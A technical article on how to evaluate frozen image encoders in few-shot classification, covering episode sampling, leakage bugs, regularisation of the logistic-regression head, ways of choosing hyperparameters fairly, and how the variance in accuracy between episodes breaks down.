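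Results are also noisier when N and K vary between episodes. Luo and colleagues report ±1.4 over 600 episodes for a supervised ResNet-50 on Plant Disease, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between episodes if ±1.4 is the usual 95% confidence interval. With fixed N and K, the supervised ResNet-50 of Lee and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 11 points at one shot and 7 at five. The comparison is rough because Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, but fixed N and K are the better choice for comparing encoders.

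### Which classes end up together

Uniform sampling ignores how closely classes are related. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that telling dogs from chairs may be a different kind of problem from telling dog breeds apart. For ImageNet, their sampler uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The sampler picks a random category, such as a group of related animals, and takes the classes under that category. Luo and colleagues do the same for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, and sample uniformly on their other nine datasets.

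Uniform sampling rarely produces an episode in which all the classes are closely related. Only 4 of FC100's 15,504 five-class sets come entirely from one superclass. In Plant Disease, 252 sets contain only tomato leaves, and a run of 2,000 episodes includes about one of them. A tomato grower already knows the crop and only needs to identify the disease. To test features for that use, an evaluator should draw all five classes from the ten tomato classes and report the result next to the ordinary score. The tomato score will probably be lower, since recognising the crop no longer helps.

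### Errors that don't announce themselves

The simplest sampling mistake, which can still produce plausible scores, is to draw the support and query images in two separate steps, so that some support images are drawn again as queries. The head was fitted to these images and nearly always classifies them correctly. With K support images drawn from the M images in each class, an average share K/M of the queries are repeats, which inflates the score by about (K/M) × (1 − accuracy). For SimSiam at five shots, the inflation is 0.4 points on FC100 and 3.2 points on CUB200, which has 59 images per class. The CUB200 figure is more than six times the reported ±0.48.

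Comparing file names in the two sets catches the mistake directly. Replacing each image's feature vector with random numbers before running the evaluation also catches it, and tests the rest of the code. A correct sampler then gives 20% accuracy in 5-way episodes, while this bug gives about 27% on five-shot CUB200.

Batch normalisation, used in ResNet-50 and many other networks, can leak information between query images. During training, it rescales each image's values using the mean and variance of its batch. During evaluation, the network should use stored averages instead. If the evaluator forgets to switch, each query's features depend on the other images in its batch. *Learning to Propagate Labels* (2018) noted that some well-known methods benefited from this leak, although their papers did not describe them as using the query set.

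In *TaskNorm*, Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy depends on the query batch for MAML, a method that updates the network's weights in every episode. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, MAML scored 45.5% with all queries in one batch and 26.9% with one query at a time. The 19-point drop shows how much MAML relied on the batch. Its unfair gain was only about three points, because the best alternative that didn't share information among queries reached 42.4%. Bronskill and colleagues argue that papers must label methods that share information in this way.

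With stored features, forgetting to switch the encoder to evaluation mode can lower the score rather than raise it. Images often pass through the encoder in folder order, so a batch may contain a single class, and rescaling with that batch's statistics then removes some of what distinguishes the class. The evaluator can check for this by encoding one image alone and again in a batch. The two vectors should be identical apart from rounding.

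Transductive methods deliberately use the query set, classifying all the queries in an episode together. They are legitimate when a user has a batch of unlabelled images, but ordinary episodes also give them information that no user would have, because every class has exactly Q queries. PT-MAP, for instance, assigns an equal share of the queries to each class.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) kept 75 queries per episode but drew the class proportions at random instead of keeping them equal. Each class had 15 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, PT-MAP's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 67.1%, which put it below SimpleShot, a nearest-centroid method that classifies each query separately. SimpleShot scored 80.1%, with no significant change. In *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query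 Sets* (2022), seven leading transductive methods also lost accuracy on more realistic query sets.

A logistic-regression head fitted only on the support set classifies each query independently, but the code around it can still make predictions depend on the other queries. Subtracting the query set's average feature vector before classifying does this, for example, so the evaluator should compute any such average from the support set or the pretraining images. Scoring the queries one at a time is a good general test, since a method that ignores the rest of the query set gives the same predictions as when it scores them together.

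Some evaluators add altered copies of the support images, such as different crops, to give the head more training data. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* used 160,000 such views on 16-shot ImageNet, or ten per labelled image. The last error is to give these copies to only one of the methods being compared, which mixes the effect of the copies with that of the method. This is easy to spot in code, because the head's training data has more than N × K rows, but much harder to see in a published table, especially if the competing scores were copied from other papers.

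### Saving the episodes

A comparison of encoders should use the same episodes for each one, which also makes small differences easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues fixed their 600 episodes by setting NumPy's random seed to 10. Luo and colleagues also fixed the seed, and *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* uses five published seeds with 300 episodes each. In detection, *Decoding Frozen Vision Representations for Training-Free Few-Shot Pineapple Detection* (2026) likewise scores every method on the same five support draws.

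A seed alone doesn't make episodes reproducible, because it fixes only the random numbers. The images they select depend on the code, the library version and the order of the files. The copy of CUB200 that Lee and colleagues used has eight fewer images than Caltech's. The same seed and code would draw different episodes from the two copies, and nothing in the output would show the difference.

It is safer to save the episodes themselves, with the classes and the file names of the support and query images for each one. Storing the images as numbers would take less than a megabyte for 2,000 five-shot episodes, which have 200,000 entries. File names take more space but still work if someone's copy of the dataset has a different order or is missing a few images. Lafargue and colleagues released the task descriptions of their benchmark along with the seeds and accuracies.

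It also helps to draw the images once for the largest K and use each class's first support image for the one-shot version. The one-shot and five-shot scores then come from the same classes and queries, so the difference between them reflects only the extra labels.

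## Fitting a logistic-regression head in each episode

For each episode, the evaluator fits a new head on the feature vectors of the support images. scikit-learn does this in one line of code, but the strength of the penalty on the weights, which is set in that line, can change a score by a few points. The ± on the score doesn't reflect this choice, because every episode uses the same penalty strength.

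### The model and its penalty

The head has a weight vector $w_c$ and an intercept $b_c$ for each of the N classes. For an image with feature vector $x$, the score of class c is $w_c \cdot x + b_c$. The softmax function turns the N scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the head predicts the class with the highest one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{\,w_c \cdot x + b_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

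To fit the head, the solver looks for the weights and intercepts that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \lVert w_c \rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N K} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of support image i. The right-hand sum is the loss, which is small when the head gives every support image's true class a high probability. The left-hand sum is the penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. The number γ sets the balance, and a smaller γ means a stronger penalty. scikit-learn calls this setting C (it has nothing to do with the number of classes in the dataset) and uses 1 unless the user changes it. Its default solver doesn't penalise the intercepts.

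With ResNet-50 features and five classes, the head has 10,245 parameters. At five shots, the solver fits them to 25 images, so a perfect fit is almost always possible. For each class, the solver could use a weight vector that gives that class's five images a score of 1 and the other twenty a score of 0. Finding one means solving 25 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns, or 512 for a smaller encoder such as ResNet-18. These equations have infinitely many solutions unless the feature vectors of some support images are exact linear combinations of the others.

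When the classes are perfectly separated, the loss of an unpenalised fit has no minimum. Multiplying the separating weights by 10 leaves every predicted class the same but can raise the probability of the correct class from 40% to 99.98%. The loss therefore keeps falling as the weights grow, and the result depends on when the solver stops. *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification* (Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues, 2021) gives perfect separation as a reason why the usual statistical corrections are hard to apply with so few images.

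Infinitely many classifiers label the support set perfectly. The penalty determines which one the evaluator gets, because with it exactly one set of weights minimises the objective. Accuracy on the support set can't help choose γ, since the classifier gets all 25 images right for most values of γ.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows what the weights are made of:

$$w_c = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{NK} \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = c] - p_c(x_i)\big)\, x_i$$

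The bracket is the head's remaining error on image i, where $\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the support vectors, and images with larger remaining errors get more weight.

### The same setting means different things

If an encoder's features all become s times longer, weights that are s times smaller give the same scores, and their penalty is s² times smaller. Multiplying the features by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying γ by s². If one encoder's vectors have a typical length of 10 and another's have a typical length of 30, the default setting penalises the second encoder's head nine times more weakly, which is an unintended difference between the two evaluations.

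The length of the support vectors has a large effect on the fitted head. In a one-shot episode with γ = 1 and five support vectors at right angles to each other, the head gives each support image's own class a probability of only 36% if the vectors have length 1, but 99.4% if they have length 30. Both heads predict the same classes in this symmetrical case, but real support vectors are less regular, and changing their length also moves the boundaries between classes.

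The usual remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1. Tian and colleagues found that this added about two percentage points of one-shot accuracy on FC100 and other benchmarks. Laenen and Bertinetto also subtract the mean feature vector of the network's training images before scaling, and call the combination "considerably beneficial for performance".

Subtracting the mean does not by itself affect a logistic regression, because the free intercepts absorb it, but it matters when the vectors are then scaled to length 1. ResNet-50 features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the vectors point in roughly the same direction and stay close together after scaling. If two scaled vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4, compared with 2 for vectors at right angles. For the fit, that is like making γ five times smaller. An evaluator who scales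 without centring may therefore still be treating encoders unequally.

The number of shots also changes the balance between the loss and the penalty, because scikit-learn sums the loss over the support images instead of averaging it. Tian and colleagues also use a sum in their definition of the head. Going from one shot to five gives the loss five times as many terms, while the penalty stays the same. Repeating each support image five times in the example above adds no information but raises the head's confidence from 36% to 67%. Adding altered copies of the support images weakens the penalty relative to the loss in the same way.

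A weaker relative penalty at higher K is reasonable, because more data justifies relying on the data more. But the gain from one shot to five shots then includes the effect of changing the head's regularization. Dividing γ by K would keep the balance between the loss and the penalty fixed.

Other software averages the loss, and papers that use it report a "weight decay" v instead of γ, where γ = 1/(v × N × K). *How to Fine-tune Models with Few Samples* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) uses a weight decay of 0.001, which would correspond to γ = 200 in a 5-way 1-shot episode and γ = 40 at five shots. Both are far above scikit-learn's default of 1, but the match is only rough because training there also stopped after 100 passes through the support set.

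### When logistic regression is the same as nearest centroid

With two classes and one labelled image of each, the penalised head has a simple form. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two support vectors and $w = w_1 - w_2$ for the difference between the weight vectors. The intercepts are free, so the solver adjusts them until the head is equally confident about both images, which puts the boundary through the midpoint between them. Any part of w that is perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$ would add to the penalty without separating the images any better, so w points along $x_1 - x_2$. The boundary is therefore

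$$(x_1 - x_2) \cdot \left(x - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right) = 0$$

With two classes and one support image per class, the decision boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line segment between the two images, so each query goes to the class of the nearer image, as with a nearest-centroid head. For support vectors at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the boundary is $2a + b = 5$, where a and b are the two coordinates. A query at (3, 0) has $2a + b = 6$, so it goes to the second class, whose support vector is nearer. γ changes the head's confidence but not its predictions.

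With five classes this may not hold, because all five support images affect every weight vector. If a sparrow is more like a finch than a wren, adding it to the episode tilts the boundary between finch and wren. The nearest-centroid boundary between two classes, by contrast, depends only on those two classes.

The difference is easiest to see when the penalty is very strong. The head's probabilities are then all close to 1/N, and the formula for the weights gives each class a score proportional to

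$$(m_c - \bar m) \cdot (x - \bar m)$$

where $m_c$ is the average support vector of class c and $\bar m$ is the average of all the support vectors. A nearest-centroid head picks the class with the highest value of nearly the same expression, with $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_c - \bar m\rVert^2$ subtracted. Without the subtraction, logistic regression favours classes that lie far from the middle. If the centroids are all equally far from it, the two heads agree. With two classes they always are.

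A very strong penalty can make the logistic-regression head misclassify its own support images. For example, if the features are single numbers and three classes have one support image each, at 0, 1 and 3, the head assigns the image at 1 to the class at 0. A nearest-centroid head can't make that mistake at one shot. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, where the support images' feature vectors tend to be more evenly spread, and the two heads usually score about the same.

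*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the researchers behind FewTrans, compares the two heads on 25 combinations of network and pretraining method, with 2,000 5-way 5-shot episodes on each of nine datasets from Meta-Dataset. The accuracies of the two heads never differ by more than about one percentage point. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the 25 combinations. DINO is a self-supervised method, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

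| Encoder | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression | Cosine head | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-50 | 71.05 | 71.49 | 74.57 | 79.98 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 78.96 | 79.57 | 81.51 | 84.92 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 81.23 | 82.01 | 84.44 | 88.04 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 83.04 | 83.22 | 84.20 | 90.26 |

This supports comparing a paper that used one of the first two heads with a paper that used the other, but it is an average over nine datasets and is weak evidence about any single one.

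### Cosine heads

A cosine head is a logistic regression in which the image's feature vector and each class's weight vector have length 1, so each class's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the head usually multiplies it by a constant such as 10. Without the constant, a five-way head could never give any class a probability above 65%.

The cosine head scored higher than ordinary logistic regression for 24 of the 25 combinations in the 2023 study, by up to 3.9 points. This is probably because no class can gain an advantage from a long weight vector, which removes the preference for classes far from the middle. The gain varies by encoder. It is 3.1 points for MoCo v2 and 1.0 for CLIP in the table, so switching heads would narrow the gap between them by about two points. An evaluator who uses a cosine head therefore has to use it for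 every encoder.

Some evaluations avoid fitting a head. *Learning Visual Representations via Language-Guided Sampling* (2023) adds up the cosine similarities between a query and each class's support images, predicts the class with the largest total, and averages over 5,000 5-way 5-shot episodes. This method has no γ to choose and needs no solver, so it is a useful check on whether an encoder's lead under logistic regression depends on the head.

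### Firth's correction

Logistic regression without a penalty maximises likelihood, and maximum-likelihood estimates are biased when there is little data. Ghaffari and colleagues illustrate this by estimating a coin's chance of heads as 1 divided by the average number of tosses until the first head. For a fair coin and two runs, that estimate averages 0.61 instead of 0.5. David Firth proposed a general correction in 1993, which gives exactly 0.5 on average for this coin.

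Ghaffari and colleagues worked out what the correction becomes for a softmax head when the features have more dimensions than there are support images. It turns into a simple extra term that pulls the predicted probabilities towards 1/N:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{NK}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\log p_c(x_i)\Big]$$

The second term grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so the head can't give any class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. With five classes and λ = 0.1, the best possible fit gives each support image's true class a probability of 92.7%. Infinitely many sets of weights produce those probabilities, so in practice the starting point or a small ordinary penalty on the weights determines which set the solver finds.

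Ghaffari and colleagues froze encoders trained on miniImageNet and fitted heads in 16-way episodes, with more than 800 trials per setting. Firth's term raised accuracy by only about 0.5 to 2.5 points, with larger gains at more shots, while an ordinary penalty made almost no difference. The ordinary penalty probably had little effect because the unpenalised baseline trained for a fixed 400 passes with a small learning rate, and stopping early also keeps the weights small. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that the penalty determines the classifier.

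They also tested the term on CUB200 with encoders trained on other datasets, adding it to a method that generates extra training examples. With an encoder trained on miniImageNet, accuracy in 10-way episodes rose from 37.14% to 37.40% at one shot and from 59.77% to 60.77% at five shots.

Ghaffari and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced bias, but it is hard to be sure because their formula is the same as that of label smoothing, a common training trick that discourages overconfidence. The cause hardly matters for comparing encoders, because the correction isn't worth using there. It gains a quarter of a point at one shot but adds a second setting, λ, which they chose using a separate set of labelled classes.

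### Choosing the penalty honestly

Choosing the γ with the highest query accuracy uses the test labels for tuning. Tuning on a large labelled validation set from the same dataset is less blatant but still unrealistic, because someone with hundreds of labelled leaves wouldn't fit a head on 25. The FewTrans paper (Luo et al.) calls this the "validation set illusion".

Choosing the settings on a different dataset is fair, but those settings may not carry over. Luo and colleagues searched for the best settings in one-shot tasks with DINOv2-small, fine-tuning the encoder instead of freezing it. On average, 50 passes through the support set worked best for Plant Disease and 10 for UCF101, a set of frames from action videos. The best learning rate for the head was ten times higher on Plant Disease than on CIFAR-100. Across ten tasks from a single dataset, EuroSAT, the best learning rate for the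 head ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. Some of that range is noise, because several settings may do about equally well on a single task. Logistic regression on frozen features has only γ to set, so this should be less of a problem, but these experiments didn't test that.

Cross-validation uses only the support set. The evaluator splits the images into five parts, fits the head on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. This is impossible with one shot, because holding out an image leaves its class with no training images. In a 5-way, 5-shot episode, the accuracy estimate comes from 25 test predictions. If the true accuracy is 70%, chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

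*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) compared the accuracy estimated from each support set with the accuracy on a much larger query set, for five few-shot methods. On miniImageNet, each combination of method and estimator came within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy in at most slightly more than half of the episodes. When the estimates were used to rank the five methods within an episode, the correlation with the true ranking was at most about 0.4.

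Holding out one image at a time for testing gave especially poor estimates of accuracy. For one method on miniImageNet, the estimate was 21% when the true accuracy was 64%. Holding out an image leaves its class with four training examples while the other classes keep five, so the test image always comes from the smallest class.

However, a poor estimate of accuracy can still be good enough for choosing a penalty. Shimabucoro and colleagues used five-part cross-validation to set the penalty of a logistic-regression head separately in every 5-way 5-shot episode:

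| Dataset | Standard head | Penalty chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 71.17 ± 0.73 | 72.89 ± 0.74 |
| miniImageNet | 59.36 ± 0.65 | 62.11 ± 0.70 |
| Meta-Album | 59.36 ± 1.69 | 58.46 ± 1.75 |

Accuracy improved on the first two datasets. On Meta-Album, which combines images from many different fields, it fell by less than a point, well within the uncertainty. Cross-validation is therefore defensible at five shots, particularly if the standard setting was poor, but it can't help at one shot.

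The same paper shows how much choosing a method by its query accuracy can raise a score. On CIFAR-FS, picking the method with the highest query accuracy in each episode, out of five, gave 80.11%, while the best single method scored 72.06%. Part of that eight-point gain is a real benefit of matching the method to the episode, but part is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores is usually too high. Choosing γ separately in each episode by query accuracy would inflate a score in the same way.

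### Averaging over settings

FewTrans avoids choosing. In each episode, Luo and colleagues fit a classifier with every setting in a grid, average the scores that the classifiers give each class, and predict the class with the highest average. For H settings, with $g_h(x)$ for the vector of class scores under setting h, the combined score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h(x)$$

One test on 50 one-shot EuroSAT tasks fine-tuned DINOv2-small with nine combinations of learning rates. The single settings scored between 42.48% and 71.01%, with a mean of 59.98%, while an ensemble that averaged their outputs scored 70.21%. A setting picked at random would score 11 points below the best on average, whereas the ensemble scored less than one point below it. On Aircraft, the nine settings all scored between 60% and 62%, and the ensemble scored 63.39%.

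The method still requires some tuning, because someone has to choose the grid. Luo and colleagues centre it on the settings that worked best on a separate dataset, then extend the learning rates by a factor of five in both directions. Accuracy hardly changed when they used a factor of three or ten instead. The grid only has to include good settings, which is much easier than finding the best ones.

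With a frozen encoder, fitting the ensemble's nine logistic regressions on stored features takes little longer than fitting one. But a weak penalty produces large weights and therefore large scores. In the example with five perpendicular vectors of length 1, the gap between the scores of the correct class and the others is 0.8 when γ is 1 and 6.5 when γ is 900. If the scores were simply averaged, the heads with the weakest penalties would decide most predictions. Averaging the probabilities instead reduces this problem, because no probability can exceed 1.

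A simpler approach also works for comparing encoders. The evaluator centres and scales the features, fixes γ before seeing any test results, and repeats the comparison with γ ten times smaller and ten times larger. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report that it depends on the penalty.

### Do frozen heads suffice?

Researchers disagree about whether freezing the encoder reduces accuracy. Lafargue and colleagues compared fine-tuning with logistic regression and with nearest centroid, using CLIP and DINO on nine datasets, for a total of 36 comparisons. They ran every method on the same 5-way 5-shot episodes. Fine-tuning was significantly better in 4 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, and the other 18 were inconclusive. They concluded that fine-tuning isn't worth the extra computation, but cautioned that the result depends on the fine-tuning settings.

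In FewTrans, by contrast, fine-tuning did better than a linear head on frozen features. With CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuning was ahead on all ten datasets and averaged 81.0%, compared with 77.2% for the linear head.

The two studies share five datasets, so the choice of datasets can't explain the whole disagreement. For CLIP, these are the gains in points from fine-tuning over a linear head, with the five-shot results for Lafargue and colleagues:

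| Dataset | FewTrans | Lafargue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Flowers | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Aircraft | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Fungi | +2.1 | −3.2 |
| Drawings (Quick Draw) | +8.1 | +0.2 |

The episodes differ because those in FewTrans vary in size and have unequal classes. The linear heads also differ, as Lafargue and colleagues used logistic regression, while Luo and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, a standard optimiser, and no penalty on the weights.

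The biggest difference is probably in the fine-tuning itself. The 2023 study by Luo and Wu's team provides a good check, because it used the same nine datasets as Lafargue and colleagues and the same kind of episode. Averaged over the nine, the two studies got almost the same accuracy with logistic regression, but very different results with fine-tuning:

| Encoder and method | Luo, Wu and colleagues | Lafargue and colleagues |
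|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logistic regression | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuning | 90.3 | 81.9 |
| DINO, logistic regression | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| DINO, fine-tuning | 88.0 | 80.5 |

Lafargue and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe therefore did much worse, while their frozen head did not do much better. Their results at different numbers of shots also suggest that the recipe was poor. Fine-tuning normally gains on a linear head as the number of labels grows, but on MSCOCO, a set of everyday objects, their fine-tuned CLIP was 0.8 points behind logistic regression at one shot and 3.1 behind at ten.

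The 2023 figures have the opposite weakness. The FewTrans paper lists the 2023 study among those that tuned their settings on a large validation set from the test dataset, so its seven-point gain from fine-tuning CLIP relied on labels that a few-shot user wouldn't have. The 3.8-point gain in FewTrans is a fairer estimate of what fine-tuning adds, because its settings came from a separate dataset. Even that may slightly overstate the benefit, since an ensemble of fine-tuned networks averages many versions of the encoder, while an ensemble of linear heads always uses the same features.

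Which approach works better also depends on the number of labels. Kim and colleagues compared a linear head on frozen features with fine-tuning on ten datasets, including CUB200 and the leaf photographs, using a small ResNet pretrained on miniImageNet. The linear head was better on most datasets at one shot, but fine-tuning did better as the number of shots rose. In the CUB200 episodes, fine-tuning usually made the query images cluster less well by species at one shot and better at five shots. Fine-tuning on a single image per class seems to distort the features without improving them.

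The 2023 study found that fine-tuning worked best even at one shot, probably because it set separate learning rates for the encoder and the head. Kim and colleagues used one learning rate for the whole network, and a rate that suits a new head is often too high for a pretrained encoder.

Fine-tuning, with a low learning rate for the encoder and several settings averaged, is worth trying when the goal is the most accurate classifier from 25 labelled leaves. It is slow to use as a test, though. Luo and colleagues needed 13.3 hours on one graphics card to fine-tune CLIP-sized networks over 600 tasks, while fitting 600 logistic regressions on stored features from a frozen encoder takes minutes.

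Fitting only a head on a frozen encoder is less of a drawback when the goal is to rank encoders. The 2023 study found nearly the same order among its 25 combinations with every head and fine-tuning method it used, but it ignored differences smaller than the confidence intervals when comparing orders. Some small leads did reverse. For example, DINO's ViT-B was 0.9 points ahead of a supervised ViT-B with logistic regression but 0.4 points behind after fine-tuning.

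## Why accuracy differs from one episode to the next

An evaluator who fixes the encoder, the head and its penalty still gets a different accuracy in every episode. Papers rarely print the size of that variation, the episode standard deviation σ, but a reader can recover it from the ± and the number of episodes. If h is the number after the ±, rearranging the usual formula gives

$$\sigma = \frac{h\sqrt{T}}{1.96}$$

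For SimSiam on one-shot CUB200, Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.56 ± 0.47% over 2,000 episodes. The standard deviation across episodes is therefore σ = 0.47 × √2,000 / 1.96, or about 10.7 points. Allowing for rounding in the published ±, σ is between 10.6 and 10.8. If episode accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 25% and 67%.

The formula works only if the ± is a 95% confidence interval over episodes. Some papers report a standard deviation instead, but you can usually tell which it is with a rough check. For example, ±0.47 points is implausibly small for a standard deviation between episodes when each episode's accuracy moves in steps of 1.3 points.

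### Three sources of spread

Every episode has new classes, new support images and new queries, and all three affect its accuracy.

Some sets of classes are easier than others. Suppose a head averaged 85% on the 36% of Plant Disease episodes whose classes all come from different crops, and 70% on the rest. These figures would fit SimSiam's one-shot average, and the difference between them would by itself produce a σ of about 7 points.

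Accuracy depends partly on which support images are drawn, because some are poor examples of their class. If the only photograph of a species shows the bird from behind, the head has to be fitted to that species from that view alone.

The queries add noise because 75 images are a small sample. A head that would classify half of all possible images correctly will typically get from 29 to 46 of the 75 right.

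Logistic regression adds no fourth source of variation, because the penalised objective has exactly one solution. Fine-tuning adds one because its result depends on the head's random starting weights and the order of the training images.

Lafargue and colleagues worked out in an appendix how the noise from the queries combines with the rest. Once the evaluator has drawn the classes and support images of episode t, its head is fixed. Let $\mu_{t,c}$ be the share of all possible images of class c that this head would classify correctly. With unlimited queries, the episode accuracy would be the average over the N classes:

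$$a_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} \mu_{t,c}$$

With a finite query set, each query of class c is right with probability $\mu_{t,c}$, so its variance is $\mu_{t,c}(1-\mu_{t,c})$. Averaging N × Q independent queries divides the typical variance by NQ. Adding the variance of $a_t$ itself gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t) = \alpha + \frac{m_1 - m_2}{NQ}$$

Here $m_1$ is the mean accuracy, $m_2$ is the mean of $\mu_{t,c}^2$ over classes and episodes, and α is the variance of $a_t$, which is the variance that would remain if every head were tested on unlimited queries.

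Lafargue and colleagues take a longer route, expanding the square of $A_t$, and arrive at

$$\alpha = \frac{m_2}{N} + m_3 - m_1^2, \qquad m_3 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{t,c}\,\mu_{t,c'}\big]$$

α can't be negative, although they allow for α ≤ 0. The first two terms add up to the average of $a_t^2$, and $m_1$ is the average of $a_t$, so α is a variance. It is zero only if every episode's head would reach the same accuracy. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) proves a related result, in which only the variance between episodes remains as the number of queries grows.

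α can be split further, into a part from the classes and a part from the support images:

$$\alpha = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid \text{classes}]\big)}_{\text{classes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}[a_t \mid \text{classes}]\big)}_{\text{support images}}$$

The left part measures how much sets of classes differ in difficulty, averaged over all the support images one could draw for them. The right part measures how much accuracy still varies when the classes stay the same.

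### How much comes from the queries

Papers don't publish $m_2$, but it can't be smaller than $m_1^2$, so the query noise is at most $m_1(1-m_1)/(NQ)$. For SimSiam on one-shot CUB200, with 75 queries, this bound is 0.4556 × 0.5444 / 75 = 0.0033, or 33 squared percentage points. The total variance is 10.7², or about 115, so at least 82 comes from the classes and support images. Even with unlimited queries, σ would be at least 9 points.

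The queries' true share of the variance is probably smaller, because a head usually does much better on some classes than on others. Suppose its accuracies on five species are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 8%. The average is 45.6%, almost the same as before, but the query noise is only 21 squared points, because results on the 90% and 8% species are fairly predictable.

The same calculation for all six SimSiam scores, again with Q = 15, gives:

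| Setting | σ (points) | σ² | Query noise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC100, 1 shot | 8.2 | 67 | 31 |
| FC100, 5 shots | 8.7 | 75 | 33 |
| CUB200, 1 shot | 10.7 | 115 | 33 |
| CUB200, 5 shots | 11.0 | 120 | 31 |
| Plant Disease, 1 shot | 10.5 | 110 | 25 |
| Plant Disease, 5 shots | 7.1 | 50 | 12 |

Queries could account for almost half of the variance on FC100, but for less than 30% on the other two datasets. Their share is also fairly large when the classes and support images cause little variation. For the few-shot method LabelHalluc, *Tiny models from tiny data* reports an accuracy of about 87% and a spread between episodes of about 5 points, which is a variance of 25 squared points. Using fifteen queries per class could add as much as 15 squared points to that. miniImageNet has 595 images per class left after a five-shot support set is drawn, and scoring all of them takes negligible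 compute, according to the paper. Doing so would reduce query noise to less than half a squared point. Whether more queries per class are worth the images they use depends on the size of the dataset.

### Classes or support images?

*Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) separates the other two sources of variation, the choice of classes and the choice of labelled images, by holding one of them fixed. With logistic regression in 5-way 5-shot episodes, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.85 points when everything varied. It was 2.02 points on average when only the labelled images changed, and 4.37 points when only the classes changed and each class kept its labelled images.

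The split is rough, since the squares of 2.02 and 4.37 add up to 23, while the square of 5.85 is 34. Still, the choice of classes clearly mattered more. The labelled images had more effect when the classes were close to each other and almost none when they were far apart. This makes sense, because almost any photograph of a pelican is enough to tell it from a hummingbird.

These results are for five shots, and the support images should matter more at one shot. Luo and colleagues call this effect the "sampling lottery". On one-shot EuroSAT tasks, they found accuracies from below 50% to above 80%, which implies a σ of at least about 8 points. They attribute the spread to the choice of training images, but they fine-tuned the encoder, so some of the spread may be noise from the fitting.

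*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, August 2026) used a frozen speech encoder, wav2vec 2.0, to classify infant cries as hunger or pain. The classes and test recordings were the same in every episode, so only the labelled recordings changed. For each number of shots, Wu drew a new set of labelled recordings 20 times and fitted the head with three random seeds for each draw.

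The logistic-regression head gave identical scores for all three seeds, so its whole spread came from the labelled recordings. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the classes of a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Labelled recordings per class | Mean macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.707 | 0.048 |

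With one labelled recording per class, the head did little better than guessing, and the standard deviation was more than twice as large as with 50. Wu concludes that the spread between episodes "dwarfs" the noise from fitting. That is true of logistic regression, where fitting adds no noise, but doubtful for fine-tuning. In an earlier run with one fixed set of labelled recordings, a fine-tuned encoder's one-shot scores had a standard deviation of 0.202 across three seeds. In the later run, the standard deviation across episodes was 0.096. Three seeds are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but these figures don't justify ignoring the noise from fine-tuning.

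Support images chosen to lower accuracy can do far more damage than random ones. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) describes a search for the support images that give the lowest accuracy. The images found all had correct labels and looked representative of their classes. In one set of examples, accuracy ranged from 5.8% to 75.9% depending on the support images. The low end is far below chance, so the head was systematically wrong there. Such support sets are probably rare in random sampling, and the study used networks trained on episodes, so these figures are of little use for estimating the σ of an ordinary evaluation.

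An evaluator with stored features can measure how much the choice of classes and the choice of support images each contribute to the variance in accuracy for a particular encoder and dataset. One way is to draw 200 sets of five classes, draw ten support sets for each, fit a head on each support set, and score it on all the remaining images of its classes. The variance among the ten heads for each class set, averaged over the 200 sets, estimates the part due to the support images, plus a little query noise. The variance between the 200 class-set averages, minus a tenth of the first estimate, estimates the part due to the classes. This takes 2,000 heads, the same number as Lee and colleagues fitted for each score.

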